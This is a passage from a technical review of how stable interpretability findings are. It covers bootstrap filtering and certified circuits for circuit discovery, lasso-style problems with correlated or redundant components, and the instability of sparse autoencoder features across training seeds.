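The studies so far use resampling to describe how much a circuit varies. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used it to decide which connections to keep. Their method is the closest counterpart to Abram and colleagues' quantile rule. They had noticed that some connections' scores change sign between samples, where a positive score means that the connection helps the model do the task and a negative score means that it hinders it. In GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, 9.1% of connections with a non-negligible score were positive in some of ten samples and negative in others.

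Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw B = 10 bootstrap samples of the prompts, each as large as the original dataset.
2. Score every connection on each sample, and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its ten scores.
3. Form the interval μ ± 1.96σ/√B.
4. Keep the connection if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold, on the positive or the negative side.
5. Build circuits of various sizes from the connections that remain, using μ as the score.

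They tested this on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of models and tasks with two scores, both computed from a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher when the circuit includes the helpful connections. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out the unhelpful connections can do the task better than the full model. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which measures distance from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better.

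The next table gives both scores on the validation data, before and after adding the bootstrap filter to the usual selection method. In the multiple-choice and science tasks, the model answers simple questions.

| Model and task | Helpful connections, before | After | Distance from model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
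| Gemma-2, indirect object | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, school science | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The score for helpful connections rises in all six cases, but the distance from the full model grows in four, and for Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task it becomes 11 times as large. The distance probably grows because the filter removes connections permanently, so even the largest circuits can't match the model. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used the filter only when looking for helpful connections.

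The filter also didn't replace tuning, because the combination of methods and the number of resamples were still chosen using the validation data. When the filter was combined with a second change to the selection method, the score for helpful connections on the test data rose in four of six cases. For GPT-2, it rose from 2.49 to 2.51.

### The interval is too narrow

The interval in step 3 should not divide by √B, although doing so makes it resemble a textbook 95% confidence interval. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a full-sized set of prompts, so the spread of these scores, σ, is the bootstrap's estimate of the standard error, and the interval should be about μ ± 1.96σ. Dividing σ by √B gives only the simulation noise from drawing B resamples instead of infinitely many, which a researcher can make as small as they like by increasing B, without collecting any new prompts.

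The consequences for the error rate follow from a short calculation, which is not in Nikankin and colleagues' paper. Take a connection with a true mean effect of zero, and measure everything in standard errors:

1. The score on the original prompts is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Each bootstrap score varies around that original score, again with variance 1.
3. The average of B bootstrap scores therefore has variance 1 + 1/B.
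4. With a threshold of zero, the connection passes if this average is more than 1.96/√B from zero.
5. The probability of passing is 2Φ(−(1.96/√B)/√(1 + 1/B)), which simplifies to 2Φ(−1.96/√(B + 1)).

With B = 10, this is 2Φ(−0.59), or about 55% instead of 5%. The table gives the result for other numbers of resamples and for the interval without the extra division.

| Resamples | Passes μ ± 1.96σ/√B | Passes μ ± 1.96σ |
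|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 7% |
| 10 | 55% | 6% |
| 15 | 62% | 6% |
| 100 | 85% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% |

More resamples make the interval in step 3 worse, and with enough of them nearly everything passes. (The calculation treats σ as known. With ten resamples it is only a rough estimate, which raises the 55% to about 57% and the 6% to about 9%.)

A connection in a trained network rarely has an effect of exactly zero, so the more practical worry is getting the sign wrong. If a connection's true effect is positive but only half a standard error, it passes the filter with the right sign about 45% of the time and with the wrong sign about 14% of the time. Nearly a quarter of such connections that pass therefore have the wrong sign, even though the filter was meant to remove connections with unreliable signs. With the wider interval, such a connection would pass with the wrong sign about 1%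 of the time.

Nikankin and colleagues may have used a threshold other than zero, but they don't report its value. A higher threshold would let fewer useless connections through. But the interval is so narrow that the filter would then mostly be an ordinary cut-off on the size of the score, and resampling would add little.

This is compatible with the better benchmark scores, because a filter can improve the circuits without having the error rate its formula suggests. Similarly, a lasso tuned for prediction can predict well while selecting 15 useless variables. But the scores aren't evidence that 95% intervals work for selecting connections, because nobody has tried correct 95% intervals here.

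An attribution score is normally an average over prompts, with no penalty shrinking it, so the quantile rule's nominal level should hold much better than it does for the lasso if the prompts are independent. Instead of bootstrapping, a researcher could also estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation across the n prompts by √n.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wanted a guarantee that a circuit wouldn't change if somebody edited the dataset slightly. Their method works with any search procedure:

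1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that are left, and note which components it selects.
3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. Classify a component as "in" if the probability of selecting it is above a threshold τ, and as "out" if the probability of leaving it out is above τ. In both cases a statistical test has to confirm this.
5. Abstain on all other components, which leaves them out of the circuit.

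The guarantee covers any r changes to the dataset, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example, and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For image classifiers, the method used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. This gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1.

To see why the formula holds, suppose that someone replaces one image. The deletion step would have removed that image anyway in 60% of runs, so the replacement can affect only the other 40%. It can therefore lower a component's selection probability by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, and the component would still be selected in most runs. After two replacements, only 36% of runs are sure to be unaffected, and the probability could fall to 31%.

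Anani and colleagues' theorem states that a component classified as "in" stays "in" after the edit, but the proof shows only that its probability stays above 50%. If that probability fell to 55%, the component would no longer pass the 95% threshold. The method would then abstain on it when rerun on the edited dataset, and the circuit would change. The proof does rule out a component going from "in" to "out" or the reverse.

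The main results compare certified circuits with ordinary ones from the same search, each at the size where it is most accurate. ResNet-101 is an image classifier, and ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that such classifiers usually get wrong.

| Model and test data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Components kept, ordinary | Components kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
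| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-2, harder indirect object, unfamiliar wording | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |

The reductions in size are impressive, particularly for GPT-2. In ResNet-101, certified circuits were also clearly better than a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the high threshold helps beyond averaging. For a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, the accuracy of certified circuits was within about two percentage points of the ordinary circuits' accuracy.

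The full ResNet-101 classifies only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, while the certified circuits classify 94% correctly. A circuit that faithfully reproduced the model would also score 7%. The scores differ because each circuit is for one class, such as crocodiles, and is tested only on pictures of that class. A circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would score 100%, so high accuracy on this test may mean that the circuit has lost the ability to recognise anything else. On ImageNet, the circuits were tested on the same images used to find them.

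For GPT-2 the guarantees are far larger, up to r = 59 with a dataset of only 100 prompts. They require a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average. The search therefore runs mostly on single prompts, and the method tests whether a connection matters for nearly every prompt taken alone. This is a sensible test, and it would help catch the differences between templates that Wu and colleagues found, but it doesn't show whether the average over 100 prompts is stable. Anani and colleagues also chose τ and p for each task by accuracy, so here too the method still involves tuning for performance.

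They report that repeating the procedure on ImageNet with new random deletions gave circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.97. This can't be compared with Méloux and colleagues' 0.561, because the images stayed the same and only the deletions changed. The 0.97 therefore measures simulation noise, as does Nikankin and colleagues' interval, because it divides by √B. Searches on new collections of images are more informative. Certified circuits usually overlapped more than ordinary ones there too, although results for both varied widely on one collection.

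### A stable decision can still be wrong

Certified Circuits, by Anani and colleagues, works much like stability selection but offers a different guarantee. Stability selection bounds the expected number of false selections, under assumptions that may not hold. The guarantee in Certified Circuits needs almost no assumptions, but it concerns only whether a decision would change.

Suppose an attribution method overestimates the importance of a useless connection because its linear approximation fails there in the same way on every prompt. The search will select that connection in every run, and the certification procedure will label it "in". The 99.9% confidence that Anani and colleagues report applies to estimating the selection probabilities from 1,000 runs, so it doesn't rule out this error.

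Anani and colleagues' software removes one practical objection to resampling, the computing time. The slow part of a search is running the network to score each example. Those scores don't depend on which other examples are in the sample, so the software calculates them once and reuses them. For one ImageNet class, this reduced the time for 1,000 runs from 1,007 seconds to 2.4, compared with one second for a single search. The same approach would work for any method that averages scores over examples, so there is little reason to stop at ten resamples.

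### The current benchmark leader

The method at the top of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses neither resampling nor intervals. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, report an average score for helpful connections of 5.6 on its secret test data, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns the scores by training:

1. Give every connection a score of zero.
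2. Pick a circuit size at random, and a pair of prompts.
3. Run the model with the highest-scoring connections mostly intact and the others mostly replaced by their activations on the second prompt.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model's original answer becomes more likely, and repeat from step 2.

Because the circuit size changes at every step, the training produces a single ranking that works for both small and large circuits. In regression terms, this is very thorough tuning for prediction, and it wins on a benchmark that measures something close to prediction. Neither of the benchmark's scores depends on whether a second dataset would give the same circuit or on how many of the selected connections are useless.

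Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in their main score. It has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others, and it gives most of its weight to large circuits. The score is an area under a curve, and half of the curve's horizontal range covers circuits with more than 50% of the connections. Less than 1% of the range covers circuits with under 1% of the connections, which are the ones a person might hope to understand. They add a measure that gives small circuits much more weight. On that measure, their standard method is either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component, so its lead is much less decisive for small circuits.

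## What does stability show when features are correlated or redundant?

When predictors are correlated, selection can miss a real variable in half the resamples, and it can pick a useless one in all of them. The earlier worked example couldn't show either problem because its predictors were exactly uncorrelated. The next two examples are also invented, and their figures come from direct calculation and normal approximations.

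### Two tests for one hormone

Suppose a study of 400 people includes two blood tests for the same hormone, whose results have a correlation of 0.99. Either test would have a least squares coefficient of about 0.25 if fitted alone. The noise again has a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 0.07.

Once the lasso has selected one test, it adds the other only if their separate coefficients differ by less than (1 − 0.99) × (0.25 − 0.07), or 0.0018. Sampling error gives that difference a standard deviation of 0.007. If the two coefficients are equal in the original data, the lasso selects each test alone in about 40% of resamples and both in the other 20%. Each test therefore has an inclusion frequency of about 60%, which falls towards 50% as the correlation between the tests approaches 1. Neither test meets a 95% rule, although the lasso selects at least one of them in practically every resample.

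One test will look slightly better in most datasets. If the difference is one standard deviation, the inclusion frequencies are about 90% and 23%, which looks like a clear ranking but is due to chance. Over many fresh datasets, the 95% quantile rule would keep one of the tests only about 9% of the time. A rule that treated the pair as a single variable would keep the pair about 95% of the time.

### A useless gene that never drops out

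Now suppose two uncorrelated genes each have a true coefficient of 0.25. Both also switch on a third gene, which has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them but no effect on the outcome. The table shows the lasso coefficients with unlimited data, when there is no sampling error.

| Penalty λ | Each real gene | Useless gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 0.007 |
| 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
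| 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The lasso doesn't select just the two real genes at any penalty, and at λ = 0.20 it selects only the useless one. This is because the useless gene can substitute for the other two with a smaller total coefficient. If its coefficient rises from 0 to 0.01, each real coefficient can fall by 0.006 with almost no loss of fit, so the sum of absolute coefficients falls by 0.002.

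This is why Meinshausen and Bühlmann needed a condition on correlations. A regression of the useless gene on the real ones gives signed coefficients that add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, above the limit of 1. The signs matter because if one real gene raised the outcome and the other lowered it, the substitution would shrink one coefficient and increase the size of the other by the same amount. A single real variable can't violate the condition, since a correlation never exceeds 1.

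Bach notes that if the condition fails, the probability that the lasso gets every coefficient's sign right tends to 0 for any λ that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Researchers can't check the condition on real data without already knowing which variables are relevant.

Resampling doesn't expose the error, because every resample has roughly the same correlations, and more data makes the error more stable. With λ = 0.07, the lasso selects the useless gene in about 70% of fresh datasets of 400 people, 99.6% of those with 10,000, and practically all of those with 40,000. A 95% rule would therefore keep the gene at the two larger sample sizes.

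If λ instead shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the selection probability stays near 70% at any sample size. Bolasso can then succeed without the condition, because a gene with a 70% selection probability will usually be missing from at least one of 128 resamples.

### Selecting groups

The lasso picks one near-duplicate and drops the others, which may or may not matter depending on what the researcher wants to find. Arbet and colleagues tested this in a second simulation, with 600 people and 1,000 genetic variants. They gave each of five causal variants ten correlated neighbours, then removed the causal variants because real studies often don't measure them. They counted a causal region as found if a method selected at least one variant whose correlation with the removed causal variant was 0.3 or more.

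The lasso, with λ set by permutation at a 1% error rate, found 78% of the regions but only 17% of the linked variants. Testing each variant separately found 75% of the regions and 34% of the linked variants. With a stricter cut-off of 0.5 for a link, the lasso found slightly more regions (76% against 74%) and about half as many linked variants (23% against 45%). So the lasso found at least as many regions even though it left out more neighbours. Arbet and colleagues point out that a follow-up analysis can easily look up the neighbours of a selected variant.

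An inclusion-frequency rule would have trouble with correlated predictors, because the lasso can choose a different one in each resample. The simplest remedy is to count a group as selected whenever the lasso selects any of its members. The researcher needs to define the groups without looking at the outcome, for example by clustering highly correlated predictors. Another option is to replace each cluster with its average before fitting the lasso.

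Larger groups are more likely to be selected by accident. If each of 20 unrelated useless variables has a 5% chance of selection, the chance that at least one is selected is 64%. Correlation within the group lowers this figure by an unknown amount, so the error rate of the group rule has to be estimated separately, which can be done by shuffling the outcomes and repeating the analysis.

The elastic net keeps near-duplicates together without predefined groups if the squared penalty is large enough. In the hormone example, a weight of w = 0.5 with λ = 0.14 leaves the absolute-value part of the penalty at 0.07. Each test's inclusion frequency then rises from 60% to about 95% when the data favour neither. With w = 0.25 and λ = 0.28, the frequency is above 99%.

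None of this helps with the useless gene. The elastic net makes that problem slightly worse, because its squared penalty is smaller when an effect is spread over correlated variables. With w = 0.5 and unlimited data, the elastic net raises the useless gene's coefficient from 0.05 to 0.07. Putting all three genes in one group would give a correct but vaguer answer.

### Backup components

Neural networks often contain parts that can perform the same function. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two early findings. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that do little during a normal run of the indirect-object task, but take over when a researcher disables the heads that usually supply the name. McGrath and colleagues saw similar compensation after removing important heads or layers, and called it the hydra effect.

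Patching one component at a time underestimates the importance of both the main component and its backup. Removing the main component has a smaller effect because the backup takes over its function, and removing the backup has hardly any effect while the main component still works. In the hormone example, low inclusion frequencies are at least a sign that something is wrong. With a backup component there may be no such sign, because the backup gets a low score on every prompt and the search leaves it out every time.

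Chen and colleagues report an extreme case in GPT-2. Removing any one of three connections left the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is strange, because the three connections form a single chain from input to output, so removing one should already break it. A test that removed one connection at a time and measured accuracy would reject all three.

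In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found redundancy that doesn't depend on a backup component becoming active. In this small study, Yavuz gave three language models two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This usually made the model favor the intermediate answer, which is Simba in this example.

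He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Of the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change it. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so any subset with a large enough total will change the answer. This fits his finding that such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower.

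### Several circuits that all pass

If parts of a network are interchangeable, several circuits can meet the same standard. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the group behind the bootstrap study of circuits, shows how many there can be. The group trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

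Researchers found 85 circuits in an XOR network that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid readings. Testing more inputs would not narrow these down, because XOR has only four input combinations and the researchers had already tested them all, with some random noise added.

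The number 85 probably overstates how many mechanisms there are, since a circuit can qualify even if it contains superfluous connections. But the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by penalising the reuse of connections from an earlier circuit. On the indirect-object task they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were each 100% accurate with everything else set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 connections.

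Even without the penalty, 20 searches that differed only in their random starting values selected about 990 connections each, and just 20 connections were common to all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that there is no common core, but 20 random selections of that size would almost certainly have no connection in common. When they intersected circuits until 11 connections were left, a circuit of those 11 alone still gave the right answer on over 90% of the prompts. Bolasso would select in the same way, by keeping only what all the runs share.

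The core isn't essential either. Chen and colleagues barred the search from using the three most important connections, the same three as in the removal test. It then found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task, but it did find accurate circuits for each of the task's two word orders separately.

The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they must reproduce. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between circuits was 0.06 when the search only rewarded choosing the right name, and 0.34 when the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

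Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using common words for some searches and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with one group of words usually helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Harmless swapping, as between the two hormone tests, could therefore partly explain why circuits from resampled prompts overlap only modestly. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

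Circuits that differ aren't always interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and reports that the two circuits worked on each other's variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. Low overlap alone can't distinguish interchangeable circuits from different mechanisms, so researchers need to test each circuit on the other's prompts.

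### Stable but misleading components

Patching is an experiment, so it avoids the ordinary confounding that caused the lasso's error about the third gene, but it can still produce the same error on every prompt. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had practically no effect. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions and on ten new ones.

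A bootstrap over questions would give that neuron an inclusion frequency of 100%. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model needs, not information about a particular country. There is no evidence that the neurons hold the answer, and only an intervention other than zeroing could distinguish these two roles.

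A component can also be stable because the model uses it for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of attention heads and larger blocks were consistent across examples of a task, and that removing the recurring parts did more damage than removing random ones. But these circuits were largely the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. To support a claim about one task, a stability check therefore needs a comparison with other tasks.

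### Different seeds, different features

When the candidates are features from a sparse autoencoder, the list of candidates can itself change between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched features one-to-one between two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output weights gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

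By this standard, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two dictionaries of 32,000 features for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had good automatic explanations, so a feature that is easy to interpret may not reappear with another seed.

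Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. Their best autoencoders for Pythia-160M reached 0.80, but this is the average similarity of matched features, not the share of features that match. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and used a smaller dictionary. The two results are therefore compatible. Average similarity fell from 0.96 for the most frequently active features to 0.51 for the rarest.

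Song and colleagues also reproduced the hormone problem in artificial data with known true features. With 160 dictionary entries for 80 true features, the learned features matched the truth with an average similarity of 0.95, but the features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were spare entries, each run could learn any of several good matches for the same true feature. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that the features are wrong.

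Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured something close to an inclusion frequency in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% had one in at most 5%. The unstable features mattered little individually. Removing four times as many of them as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

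Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. But each run divided that region differently. This is a reason to select groups of features, since a region can be reproducible even when no single feature in it is. Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that ambiguity in how to divide a region is enough to produce unstable features, but they did not show that it explains all unstable features in real models.

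More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and training briefly from those. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

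They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic explanations could still score highly. Stability across seeds therefore revealed a failure that the explanation scores did not.

The amount of training data also affects stability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match was 2% with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million, even though the reconstructions were already nearly as good. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights. Agreement might be even lower with different seeds.

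### What a resampling study has to vary

Resampling prompts with one fixed dictionary can't reveal this variation. If feature 1,507 has a high score on every prompt, it will be in every resampled circuit, whether or not a second dictionary would contain anything like it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing on average. A circuit of ten typical features could have a perfect Jaccard index under the bootstrap and still lose two or three of them when someone retrains the autoencoder. To measure this variation, researchers have to train several dictionaries, repeat the selection with each, and match the selected features across dictionaries.

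How much a study needs to vary depends on its claim. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it, except that a claim about attention heads or connections needs no dictionary.

| Claim | What to vary |
|---|---|
| These components matter for prompts of this kind, under this intervention | Prompts, resampled by template if they come from templates |
| They matter for the task, however it is worded | Templates and variants of the task |
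| The model relies on the information they carry | The intervention, such as zeros, averages and values from other prompts |
| This is the only circuit for the task | The search's starting values and settings, with a deliberate search for alternatives |
| These features are natural units of the model's computation | The dictionary's seed, size and training data |
| Models trained in this way solve the task like this | The training run of the model itself |

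The last row is unnecessary for a claim about GPT-2 alone, since there is only one set of GPT-2 weights to explain. It also takes the most compute, because each repetition means training another language model. Varying the intervention takes much less, because Yavuz only had to rerun the same prompts with different replacement values.
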